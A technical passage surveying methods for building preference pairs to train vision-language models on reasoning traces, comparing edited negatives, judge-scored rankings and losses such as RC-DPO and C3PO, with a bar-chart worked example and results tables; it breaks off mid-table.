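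Using the small model avoids paying for thousands more Gemini edits, but it gives up the main advantage of editing. The model receives only the image and the question, not the chosen trace, so it writes a whole new response. The developers don't know whether that response contains an error, or what and where the error is.

GPT-5-mini graded the trained models on five safety benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of responses with the top grade, along with average accuracy on five general benchmarks:

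| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safety | Helpfulness | Rigor of the trace | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 52.9 | 19.3 | 66.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.2 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 77.0 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | 84.4 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 86.3 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 66.8 |

DPO improved all three grades, and running it before GRPO worked better than GRPO alone. General accuracy hardly changed. However, fine-tuning used only 6,000 examples, so the DPO stage also added many more good traces from Gemini. Fine-tuning on those extra traces would show how much the faulty ones contributed.

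The experiments also don't show which errors are worth inserting. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of removing whole categories of tools and parts of the GRPO reward, but they didn't compare the five error types.

### What each error can teach

The bar chart trace can be edited in similar ways. In the good trace, the model reads beef as 10 and lamb as 7, subtracts, and answers 3.

| Inserted error | Rejected trace | Answer | What the pair can teach |
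|---|---|---|---|
| Misread value | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches 6. 10 − 6 = 4. | 4 | Reading the height of a bar |
| Wrong object | The beef bar reaches 10. The pork bar reaches 4. 10 − 4 = 6. | 6 | Using the bar that the question names |
| Wrong operation | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches 7. 10 + 7 = 17. | 17 | Choosing a calculation that fits the question |
| Missing step | The beef bar reaches 10. The difference is 3. | 3 | Stating both heights before comparing them |
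| Contradiction | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar reaches 7. 10 − 7 = 3. | 4 | Giving the answer that the trace supports |

Zhou and colleagues classify matching a question's words to the right part of an image as perception, so the first two errors are perception failures and the other three are cognition failures. But the misread value is the only error that can't be detected without the chart. The wrong object can be detected from the text alone, because the question asks about lamb and the trace mentions pork. A harder version would say "The lamb bar reaches 4", which is the height of the pork bar. The text would then be consistent, and detecting the error would require the chart.

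The trace with the missing step still has the right answer, so answer checking would never reject it. Removing the step also makes the rejected trace shorter, so a model might learn to write longer traces in general. Kong and colleagues make a more drastic edit of the same kind by deleting tokens that depend on the image.

After an editor inserts a misread value, "leave the rest alone" can mean keeping the later calculations unchanged or keeping the same steps but recalculating with the wrong value. If the editor changes the lamb bar to 6 but keeps "10 − 7 = 3", the trace contradicts itself, and a model can detect the error without the chart. If the editor carries the 6 through, as in the table, the rejected trace contains the arithmetically correct "10 − 6 = 4", and DPO makes that calculation less probable too. The damage is probably limited, because the chosen traces also contain correct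 subtractions.

Lahlou and colleagues avoided this choice by ending each pair at the faulty step. When they instead kept the correct later steps in both traces, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. The difference is only 17 problems, but it is consistent with the later steps conflicting with the corrupted one.

### Errors that the model would never make

The main objection to edited negatives is that their errors are artificial. A model may rarely make such errors on its own, and it may recognize them by surface signs unrelated to the image.

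A small calculation shows the cost of an unrealistic error. Suppose that a model is about to write the height of the lamb bar. It gives 7 a probability of 0.60, but often misreads the bar as 6 and almost never as 2. The chosen trace has 7. Treat training as adjusting the score of each number directly, and let one update raise the chosen number's score by 1 and lower the rejected number's score by 1:

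| Next number | Before | After an update with 6 rejected | After an update with 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| All others | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both updates help, because both raise the score of 7. But rejecting 2 leaves 6, the model's real mistake, more than twice as probable as rejecting 6 does. DPO can then keep lowering the score of 2, which widens the margin and reduces the pair's weight without making 6 much less likely.

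The results from *PORT* suggest that crude errors can still be useful. Randomizing digits produced errors that no competent model would make, yet those pairs worked better on GSM8K than pairs with steps from another model. They also beat pairs with steps that Falcon2-11B itself wrote after a first round of DPO, which gave 55.7%. That comparison is confounded because those steps also had randomized digits, but it suggests that a close match in wording can matter more than a natural source.

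*VaPR* matches the length and style of the two responses, which removes clues in the phrasing but not in the content. In two of its examples, black couches become orange and a living room's white color scheme becomes turquoise, so someone who had never seen the photographs could guess which response was true. The list of forbidden values may make this worse by ruling out common colors. DPO on such pairs could strengthen the language priors that image-blind negatives are meant to weaken, because the chosen response is what a model would guess without the image.

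A developer can check for this by giving a language model the question and both responses without the image. If the model picks the chosen response much more than half the time, the text contains clues to which one it is. Dropping the pairs that the model gets right most confidently would leave a larger share that require the image.

Xu and colleagues train a small model to produce the errors instead of writing each one. They describe its faulty traces as on-distribution, meaning similar to what the model being trained on the pairs would write, and as challenging for that model, but they report no measurement of either. The claim is more plausible for their 3-billion-parameter model, which shares its starting point with the error-writing model, than for their 7-billion-parameter one. The approach also introduces a new surface difference between chosen and rejected traces, because Gemini wrote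 every chosen trace and a much smaller model wrote every rejected one. The model trained with DPO can therefore learn to tell the two writers apart.

For future work, *VaPR* proposes another option, editing responses that the model in training gives with confidence. Everything before the edit would then be the model's own writing, and only the error would come from outside. To make the error realistic, a developer could sample the model on similar charts, note which values it confuses, and insert those. However, a confident response can be wrong, and it would then be used as the chosen trace. If the lamb bar is at 7 and the model confidently reads it as 6, an edit that changes the 6 to 7 would put the correct reading in the rejected trace.

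## Pairs ranked by the quality of the reasoning

The lucky trace about the bar chart reads beef as 9 and lamb as 6, each one unit too low, but still reaches the right answer, 3, so answer checking accepts it. To use it as the rejected trace against the sound one, a developer has to score the reasoning itself. Most methods use a model, called a judge, to do this.

### Counting false claims

RLAIF-V, whose pairs earlier experiments used for comparison, uses a model to split each response into separate claims and check each claim. It then ranks responses to the same question by the results of these checks. The better response in each pair is the chosen one, and the worse is the rejected one.

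Suppose the score is simply the number of claims the judge rejects. A judge that reads the chart correctly would then separate the two traces:

| Claim | Sound trace | Lucky trace |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the beef bar | 10, true | 9, false |
| Height of the lamb bar | 7, true | 6, false |
| Subtraction | 10 − 7 = 3, true | 9 − 6 = 3, true |
| False claims | 0 | 2 |

The procedure doesn't need an annotated answer, so it also works for open questions about photographs. But a trace can contain only true claims and still not support its conclusion. For example, "The beef bar is taller than the lamb bar. The difference is 3" contains no errors, so it ties with the sound trace. Counting errors also favors short responses, because they contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

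*Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on RLAIF-V's pairs. On MMStar, a benchmark that scores several skills separately, fine-grained perception rose from 25.2 to 29.6, while logical reasoning went from 24.4 to 24.0 and mathematics stayed at 24.0. Pairs that reward true descriptions but not valid inferences would be expected to produce this pattern, although the choice of questions in RLAIF-V could also produce it.

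### Comparing traces two at a time

Wu and colleagues prompted LLaVA-1.5-7B to explain its answers to see whether right answers come from reasoning that supports them. They found right answers with explanations that contradicted the image, left out the decisive fact or made no sense. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Their method, Self-Rationale Calibration (SRC), has five steps:

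1. **Teach the format.** Qwen2-VL-72B received 57,000 questions with their answers and wrote a rationale for each. A text-only model removed the rationales that didn't support the answer, which left about 43,000. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on nearly 20,000 of these.
2. **Sample.** The fine-tuned model writes many traces for each of 12,000 other questions, and a program keeps up to six that differ most from one another.
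3. **Check facts.** A language model writes three questions about the visual details in each trace. The model in training answers them from the image.
4. **Compare.** A scorer reads the question, the right answer, two traces and their fact checks, and rates the first trace against the second from −5 to 5.
5. **Pair.** The trace with the best overall rank becomes the chosen one and the trace with the worst rank the rejected one. After DPO, the improved model writes new traces for the next round.

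The rejected trace can therefore have a right answer, a wrong one, or the same answer as the chosen trace.

The scorer, R-Scorer, is a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on 21,000 comparisons that GPT-4o had scored. They had noticed that scores depended heavily on which trace came first in the prompt, so R-Scorer compares every two traces in both orders. If $s_{ij}$ is the score when trace $i$ comes first, the total for trace $i$ is

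$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{ij} - s_{ji})$$

Suppose trace $i$ is better than trace $j$ by $d$ points, and the scorer adds $b$ points to whichever comes first. The first trace's lead over the second is then $s_{ij} = d + b$ when $i$ comes first and $s_{ji} = -d + b$ when $j$ does. The difference between the two leads is $2d$, so $b$ cancels.

The final rank combines this total with the probability that the model in training assigned to the trace. As printed, the rank formula would select the worst trace, presumably by mistake. Results improved when R-Scorer had more weight and the model's confidence had less, with the mathematics score rising from 26.4 to 32.4.

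On MMStar as a whole, the two models that Wu and colleagues trained scored as follows:

| Model | Original | After learning the format | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.1 | 34.7 | 38.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 42.6 | 42.6 | 47.6 |

Preference training added 4.2 and 5.0 points on a benchmark that counts right answers, so the gains don't directly show that traces support their answers more often. The researchers also found that the meaning of the model's sampled responses varied less with each round, but a model can be consistently wrong.

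A comparison of scoring methods gives a better idea of what helped. Each version of LLaVA-1.5-7B had one round of preference training:

| How the traces were scored | MMStar | Fine-grained perception |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one trace at a time | 35.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, two at a time | 36.3 | 32.0 |
| R-Scorer, two at a time, no fact checks | 35.2 | 26.4 |
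| R-Scorer, two at a time, with fact checks | 36.5 | 33.6 |

Nearly all of the gain in perception disappears without the fact checks. R-Scorer never receives the image, so the fact checks are its only evidence that the beef bar reaches 10. The round also lowered the score for reasoning about individual objects from 45.6 to 40.8.

### Testing whether a trace leads to its answer

Another way to score a trace is to test how well it helps a model answer follow-up questions. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, did this for multiple-choice questions without images. The model writes 16 traces per question, then uses each trace to answer one follow-up question per option about whether that option is correct. Traces that lead to more right follow-up answers rank higher, so two traces that both reach the right option can form a pair.

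The researchers mixed these pairs with ordinary outcome-based ones. DPO on the mixture raised Llama 3 8B's score from 66.1% to 69.5% on ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, and by 0.5 and 2.1 points on two other benchmarks. Because the model was trained on both kinds of pairs, it is hard to say how much the follow-up questions contributed.

Follow-up questions can identify a vague trace that would fit several options, but not the lucky trace, because "9 − 6 = 3" would rule out 4 and 5 as well as "10 − 7 = 3" does.

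Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoME*, score each stage of a trace separately. Their model operates a phone from screenshots. It summarizes the screen, plans the next subtask, decides on an action and then writes the command, such as a tap at certain coordinates. The researchers trained reward models to predict the correct command from the screenshot, the instruction and the trace up to a given stage. The information gain of stage $e$ is

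$$\text{IG}_e = \log\frac{p(a^* \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_e)}{p(a^* \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{e-1})}$$

where $a^*$ is the correct command, $x$ is the input and $c_1, \dots, c_e$ are the stages so far. A positive value means that the stage made the correct command easier to predict.

The bar chart shows how this can catch a lucky trace. Treat each bar reading as a stage, and suppose a reward model gives the answer 3 these invented probabilities:

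| Stage | Sound: probability of 3 | Sound: gain | Lucky: probability of 3 | Lucky: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trace | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | – |
| After the beef reading | 0.70 | +0.34 | 0.20 | −0.92 |
| After the lamb reading | 0.95 | +0.31 | 0.90 | +1.50 |
| Total | | +0.64 | | +0.59 |

The totals are almost equal because the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving only the first and last. But misreading the beef bar as 9 makes the answer 3 less likely, since the difference from the true lamb value of 7 would be 2. CoME therefore looks for a chosen trace in which every stage has a positive gain.

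For each action, the model samples ten traces. The rule for pairing them depends on how many reach the correct action:

- **All ten:** The chosen trace has a positive gain at every stage and the highest combined score for gain and accuracy. The rejected trace has the lowest total gain among those with at least one unhelpful stage.
- **Some:** The chosen trace reaches the correct action, preferably with a positive gain at every stage. The rejected trace reaches a wrong action and has the lowest total gain.
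- **None:** The chosen trace is the annotated one, and the rejected trace is the sampled one with the lowest total gain. The final method leaves these pairs out because they made the results worse.

CoME thus rejects a trace with the correct action only when all ten samples are correct. The table gives the percentage of correct actions on two benchmarks of phone tasks:

| Training | AITZ | AMEX |
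|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on traces | 62.25 | 67.28 |
| + DPO with a rule-based reward | 65.37 | 70.20 |
| + DPO with information gain, correct–wrong pairs only | 65.93 | 72.15 |
| + DPO with information gain, correct–correct pairs as well | 66.98 | 72.61 |

Adding the pairs in which both actions are correct raised the score by 1.05 points on AITZ and 0.46 on AMEX. The gains are small, but they come from questions that answer checking would have discarded.

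Information gain measures how useful a stage is, so a false stage can still score well. If the lucky trace gave both heights in a single stage, the errors would cancel and the gain would be positive. In the AITZ pairs, the scores separate chosen from rejected traces mainly by their later decisions and hardly at all by how they describe the screen. The average gain from the screen summary was 0.09 for chosen traces and 0.08 for rejected ones, while the average gain from the action decision was 0.07 for chosen traces and −0.43 for rejected ones.

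### Scoring where the model looks

In some traces, the model picks a region of the image, receives an enlarged crop of it and then answers. On the bar chart, a useful region would contain the beef and lamb bars, and a useless one would contain only the title.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Visual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Preference Optimization*, rank such regions without human labels. Their method is called UV-CoT. LLaVA-1.5-7B proposes several regions and answers the question with each. A larger model, OmniLMM-12B, scores the regions and the answers, and a region's total is

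$$s = s_{\text{region}} + \gamma\, s_{\text{answer}}$$

where $s_{\text{answer}}$ is the average score of sampled answers that use the region, and $\gamma$ sets how much they count. The program then draws pairs at random, and the region with the lower total becomes the rejected one.

A version that also used some labeled data did worse when the judge scored regions without their answers. Its average across six benchmarks, which GPT-4o graded from 0 to 1, fell from 0.494 to 0.406. Models seem to be poor at judging a set of coordinates directly.

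UV-CoT also changes the DPO loss so that the size of the preference matters:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = g(s_w) - g(s_l)$$

Here $m$ is the usual DPO margin, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected sides, and $g$ is an increasing function that converts scores to the scale of the margin. The score gap raises the margin that the model has to reach, rather than multiplying the loss. With $\Delta = 1$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.50, and its weight falls to 0.50 only when the margin reaches 1. Using the ordinary DPO loss instead lowered the average from 0.494 to 0.475.

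UV-CoT raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 0.393 to 0.473 without any labeled regions. A model fine-tuned on 376,000 labeled examples reached 0.482. The regions also became more useful, since giving them to the untrained LLaVA raised its score to 0.440.

*VisRL* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2025) first fine-tunes a model on 30,000 labeled regions so that it learns the format. The model then samples two regions at a time for questions without labeled regions. If the two overlap too much, VisRL replaces the second with a random region elsewhere in the image. The model from before fine-tuning scores each region and each answer. A trace must score high on both to be chosen and low on both to be rejected.

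This rule leaves out the case most relevant to this section, a right answer drawn from an irrelevant region. Such a trace scores high for its answer and low for its region, so VisRL treats it as neither preferred nor rejected.

Training uses DPO in two stages. The first compares only the regions. The second compares regions and answers, and shows the model the crop from the chosen region when it scores both answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over 11 benchmarks rose from 0.730 after fine-tuning to 0.763 after the first stage and 0.796 after the second. Running only the second stage gave 0.759.

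Chen and colleagues also compared the regions in their pairs with human annotations. They counted a region as correct if its intersection over union with the annotated region was at least 0.5.

| Judge | Chosen right, rejected wrong (%) | Both wrong (%) | Chosen wrong, rejected right (%) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 33.4 | 1.3 | 47,000 |
| Original model | 64.6 | 33.3 | 1.6 | 30,000 |
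| Fine-tuned model itself | 54.7 | 45.3 | 0.0 | 3,000 |
| Without scores for regions | 31.0 | 53.5 | 10.0 | 86,000 |

Even with the full method, both regions are wrong in a third of the pairs. Relying on the answers alone is much worse, because a model can often answer correctly after looking in the wrong place. This and the result from UV-CoT are good reasons to score both the region and the answer.

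*Multi-Step Visual Reasoning with Visual Tokens Scaling and Verification* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses longer traces, in which a model plans a step, calls a tool, such as one that draws boxes around objects or estimates depth, receives the result and plans again. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the traces, and a language model judge filtered out incorrect ones. The preference dataset, VTS-DPO, pairs correct traces with incorrect traces for the same task.

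These pairs are used to train a verifier, not the model that reasons. After DPO, the verifier scores a trace by its log-ratio, summed over the plans and tool choices. Reasoning continues as long as each new step changes the score by at least a set amount in either direction, so even a step that sharply lowers the score keeps the reasoning going.

### What the judge costs and what it misses

Comparing every pair of six traces in both orders takes 30 comparisons per question. For SRC's 12,000 questions, that is up to 360,000 comparisons per round, in addition to the fact checks. Wu and colleagues built R-Scorer largely because GPT-4o would have been too expensive at this scale. For UV-CoT, generating and scoring the data took 80 hours on eight GPUs, while training took 60.

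A larger judge isn't clearly worth the extra computation. A 7-billion-parameter version of R-Scorer raised the MMStar result after one round from 36.5 to 36.8, but took four to five times as much computation. In CoME, reward models with 72 billion parameters did no better than ones with 7 billion (66.85% against 66.98% on AITZ). Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the larger model fitting the data so well that the gains shrank and separated the traces less clearly.

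Judges can also reward style. Comparing traces in both orders removes a preference for position, but not for length or a confident tone, because the longer trace is still longer when it comes second. If a scorer gives the longer trace an extra point, this shifts $s_{ij} - s_{ji}$ by two points instead of canceling out. R-Scorer learned from GPT-4o's scores, so it probably shares some of GPT-4o's biases. When people judged 200 sets of scores, they preferred R-Scorer's to Llama 3.1 70B's 57.6% of the time, but to GPT-4o's only 42.0% of the time. A developer could test for stylistic bias by rewording traces while keeping their claims the same and checking whether the scores change.

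Another problem with scoring each trace separately is that many traces get the same score. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave mostly 0s and 5s, while the smaller GPT-4o mini tended to give 1s and 4s. Such scores can't be used to rank two traces that both look acceptable.

The most serious failure occurs when the judge and the trained model make the same mistake. If both read every bar one unit too low, the judge accepts the lucky trace's 9 and 6 and rejects the sound trace's 10 and 7. The labels are then reversed, and DPO reinforces the misreading. Sampling more traces doesn't help, because the judge repeats the error on each one.

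SRC is exposed to this problem because the model being trained answers its own fact checks. Those checks still improved perception considerably, which suggests that a model can catch some errors when asked directly about a detail. Self-judging gave worse results in other experiments. When LLaVA-1.5-7B replaced OmniLMM-12B as the judge in UV-CoT, the average fell from 0.473 to 0.441, though it stayed above the original 0.393. In VisRL, using the fine-tuned model as its own judge left a tenth as many pairs, and more of them had two wrong regions.

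A judge from another model family may share fewer errors with the model in training, but models trained on similar data can still make the same ones. A few hundred charts with known values would be enough to measure this risk. The developer would collect the model's false readings of these charts and count how many the judge accepts.

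## What the loss compares: whole responses, traces, or one answer after two traces

Training on even a correctly labeled pair can leave the model's reasoning unchanged. Each response's log-ratio in the DPO loss is the sum of a term for the trace and a term for the answer, so the loss can fall when only the answer terms change.

Suppose the answer tokens alone produce a gap of 6 between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.6 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44, even though the model is as likely to write either trace as it was before training. The pair's weight also falls, from 0.50 to 0.35, so the trace tokens receive smaller gradients. At an answer gap of 30, the weight is 0.05.

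In the bar chart example, this kind of progress could even do harm. After "10 − 7 = 3", the model almost certainly answers 3 already, so the chosen answer's log-ratio can hardly rise. Nearly all of the 6 would have to come from making the answer 4 about 400 times less probable after the rejected trace, which ends in "10 − 6 = 4". The model would learn to contradict its trace, and it would still be as likely as before to misread the lamb bar.

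A loss can compare other things instead:

| Comparison | Chosen side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | Good trace and its answer | Bad trace and its answer |
| Answers only | Right answer after the good trace | Wrong answer after the good trace |
| Traces only | Good trace | Bad trace |
| One answer after two traces | Right answer after the good trace | Right answer after the bad trace |

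### Signs that DPO favors the answer

Kong and colleagues looked for this effect in OPA-DPO, a 2025 method that applies DPO to whole responses to reduce hallucination. They split each response into its trace and its answer. During training, the gap between chosen and rejected responses, measured against the reference model, grew faster on the answers than on the traces.

They then trained a version in which both responses in a pair had the same good trace and different answers. Its CHAIR_S score for hallucination was close to that of ordinary OPA-DPO. When they scored traces and answers separately, the traces still contained hallucinated objects more often than the answers did.

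This evidence is suggestive, but two training methods can reach similar scores in different ways. A similar score is also weak evidence on models where OPA-DPO itself has little effect. OPA-DPO lowered CHAIR_S by about 5 points on two of the paper's four models, barely changed it on a third and raised it on the fourth.

The answers in these tests are also paragraphs describing a photograph, and in one published example the answer repeats its trace almost word for word. A paragraph has many tokens that can contribute to the gap, while the answer to the bar chart question has only one. The bias toward answers may therefore be weaker on charts and mathematics problems.

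### Deriving a loss for the link between trace and answer

Kong and colleagues' method, Reasoning-Conditioned DPO (RC-DPO), dates from May 2026. Write $c_w$ and $a_w$ for the chosen trace and answer, and $c_l$ and $a_l$ for the rejected ones. The derivation starts from a comparison in which both traces lead to the same right answer, $a_w$. Because the probability of a response factorizes into trace and answer, the logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts:

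$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w, a_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l, a_w \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_l)}$$

The first part measures how much more readily the model writes the good trace. The second measures how much better the good trace supports the right answer. A comparison of whole responses splits in a similar way:

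$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w, a_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l, a_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(c_l \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid x, c_l)}$$

The part about writing the trace is the same in both equations, so Kong and colleagues leave it to the ordinary DPO loss. They add a loss only for the support that each trace gives to the right answer, again measured against the reference model:

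$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_l)}\right]\right)$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

As an invented example of how the added loss behaves, suppose the answer 3 starts with a probability of 0.98 after the sound trace and 0.40 after a damaged one, and training moves these to 0.99 and 0.20. The log-ratios are +0.01 and −0.69, the margin is 0.07, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.66. Almost all the progress comes from making the right answer less probable after the damaged trace. A paragraph-long answer leaves more room to raise the probability after the sound trace, because its probability starts far below 1.

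$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$ treats both traces as given text and includes only the probabilities of the answer tokens that follow. The traces can therefore change only through the ordinary DPO term or through weights that they share with the answers. This fits poorly with the motivation for the method, because the measurements suggested that ordinary DPO neglects the traces, and the ordinary DPO term is still the only one that trains them directly.

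$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$ is also less closely tied to the original theory than DPO is. Its two sides have different traces in their input, so, as in Image DPO, $\beta\log Z$ generally doesn't cancel.

### Searching for good traces and deleting words from others

Kong and colleagues took images and questions from RLAIF-V. They first prompted each model to write its reasoning as separate steps grounded in visible evidence, then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of its own responses in this format. The fine-tuned model served as the reference model and generated the traces for 5,000 preference pairs.

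The chosen traces come from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible reasoning steps by repeating four operations:

1. **Select.** Starting from the question, the program follows promising steps until it reaches the end of a branch.
2. **Expand.** The model writes up to three possible next steps.
3. **Simulate.** The model completes the trace and answer from a new step, and a larger model, Qwen3-VL, grades the result 0, 1 or 2.
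4. **Update.** The program includes the grade in the average for every step on that path.

After 30 rounds, the complete response with the highest grade becomes the chosen one. During selection, the program picks the step $s'$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s') + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s')}}$$

where $Q(s')$ is the step's average grade, $N(s')$ is how often the program has visited it, $N(s)$ is how often it has visited the step before, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it favors unexplored steps. (A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero.) Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and the program has visited the previous step 10 times. A next step with an average grade of 1.5 after 7 visits gets a value of 2.07, while one with an average of 1.2 after 2 visits gets 2.27. The program explores the less familiar step, even though its average is lower.

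According to the paper, the verifier checks whether a trace matches the image, whether its logic holds and whether its answer is right. But the published prompt only has Qwen3-VL split the response into claims and check each one against the image for hallucinations, and it includes no reference answer. A trace with only true claims could therefore get the top grade even if it skipped the inference needed to reach the answer.

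To make a rejected trace, the researchers sample an ordinary response and measure how strongly each word attends to the image. Attention weights set how much the network draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The researchers score each trace token by adding up its weights on all the image tokens and averaging that sum over every layer and attention head. A word made of several tokens gets the highest of their scores. They then delete the 20% of words that score highest.

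This would remove about three words from the sound bar chart trace. If they were "beef" and the two readings, the remaining text would be "The bar reaches. The lamb bar reaches. 10 − 7 = 3." In the ordinary DPO term, the damaged trace is followed by the answer that the model sampled with it, but in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$ it is followed by the chosen answer.

### Fewer hallucinations, but also fewer details

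The researchers trained four reasoning models with about 7 billion parameters each and had them write captions for 300 photographs. The CHAIR_S scores were:

| Model | Original | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.3 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

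RC-DPO has the lowest score for every model. For R1-Onevision, the drop from 36.7 to 21.7 means that 45 fewer captions mentioned an absent object. The share of hallucinated responses on MMHal-Bench also fell for all four models. General ability changed little. MM-Eureka's overall score on VMCBench, which converts many kinds of visual questions to multiple choice, rose from 80.9 to 81.6.

Part of the reduction probably comes from the models describing less of each image. AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, also measures coverage, the share of an image's annotated objects that a description mentions. For R1-Onevision, the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 35.6% to 20.8%, but coverage also fell, from 63.7% to 59.5%. Coverage dropped for the other two models with AMBER results as well. But lower coverage can't easily explain the whole improvement. For MM-Eureka, coverage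 was similar after RC-DPO and OPA-DPO (56.2% and 57.5%), but 16.2% of descriptions contained hallucinations after RC-DPO, compared with 21.5% after OPA-DPO.

Ablation experiments support each part of the method. Removing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$, the tree search or the attention-guided deletion alone raised CHAIR_S, and removing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$ raised it the most. Setting the weight $\lambda$ above 0.1 made results worse.

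Of the deletion rates tested, 20% gave the lowest CHAIR_S. Kong and colleagues suggest that deleting fewer words leaves the rejected trace too good, while deleting more destroys the structure of the reasoning.

The initial fine-tuning had already taught the models to write steps grounded in visible evidence, and these ablations don't isolate its effect. The drop from the original score therefore measures the effect of the whole procedure, not just that of the preference loss.

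### What the damaged traces may teach

One concern that the experiments don't test is that deletion leaves broken text. A model can recognize "The bar reaches. The lamb bar reaches." as faulty without the chart, so it could lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$ by making the right answer less probable after any ungrammatical trace. That would do little for its own traces, which are usually fluent even when they are wrong. For future work, Kong and colleagues suggest trying rejected traces with subtle logical inconsistencies or failures of multi-step reasoning. Training one model on traces with deleted words and another on fluent misreadings, with the same loss, would show how much the broken text matters.

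The loss may also discourage recovery from a bad trace. A model that misreads the lamb bar as 6 can still check the chart again and answer 3, but $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}}$ makes that right answer less probable after a bad trace. Such recoveries do occur, as Fang and colleagues found that a noticeable minority of answers contained no hallucination even though their traces did.

Discouraging recovery may also have a benefit. If answers follow more strictly from their traces, an error in a trace is a better reason to distrust the answer. To measure how much recovery is lost, a developer could insert one error into each of several hundred traces and count how often the model still answers correctly, before and after training.

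### Comparing the traces by themselves

Fang and colleagues' method, C3PO, adds a loss that leaves the answers out altogether. For each rejected trace, it computes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

and adds up the results for the model's ordinary trace and two that the researchers provoked into hallucinating. Answer tokens can't lower this loss. In the example with an answer gap of 6 and unchanged traces, it stays at 0.69 and the pair keeps its full weight of 0.50.

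C3PO also keeps the ordinary loss for whole responses. Fang and colleagues argue that training on traces alone doesn't ensure that the model still follows its reasoning with an answer in the required format, and that it may make the answers worse. A further term, the anchor, pushes the chosen trace and response to become more probable than under the reference model. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} + \lambda_{\text{DPO}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_{\text{anchor}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

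They removed each term in turn when training Orsta-R1:

| Training of Orsta-R1 | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Hallucinated sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.7 | 7.7 | 29.2 |
| Full C3PO | 35.3 | 6.9 | 26.3 |
| Without the trace loss | 37.3 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| Without the whole-response loss | 39.7 | 8.1 | 29.4 |
| Without the anchor | 37.7 | 7.5 | 27.2 |

Removing the trace loss raised CHAIR_S by 2.0 points, or six captions, and worsened the other measures too. Removing the whole-response loss eliminated the entire gain over fine-tuning, so comparing traces helped only when added to whole-response DPO.

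The ablation is uneven, however. The whole-response loss includes the traces, so they still receive training when the trace loss is removed. Without the whole-response loss, the preference comparison no longer includes the answers. For Orsta-R1, the whole-response loss also had twice the weight of the trace loss, so removing it took away more of the training signal.

The researchers chose that weight separately for each model, from 0.5 for R1-Onevision to 2.0 for Orsta-R1 and MM-R1. They based the choice on results from CHAIR and the sentence-level test, the same tests they use to report the method's success. This probably makes C3PO look somewhat better than it would with weights chosen on separate data.

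### Why the two methods can't be ranked

RC-DPO's CHAIR_S scores are much lower than C3PO's, but the two papers report different scores even for untrained models:

| Model | Untrained, Kong and colleagues | RC-DPO | Untrained, Fang and colleagues | C3PO |
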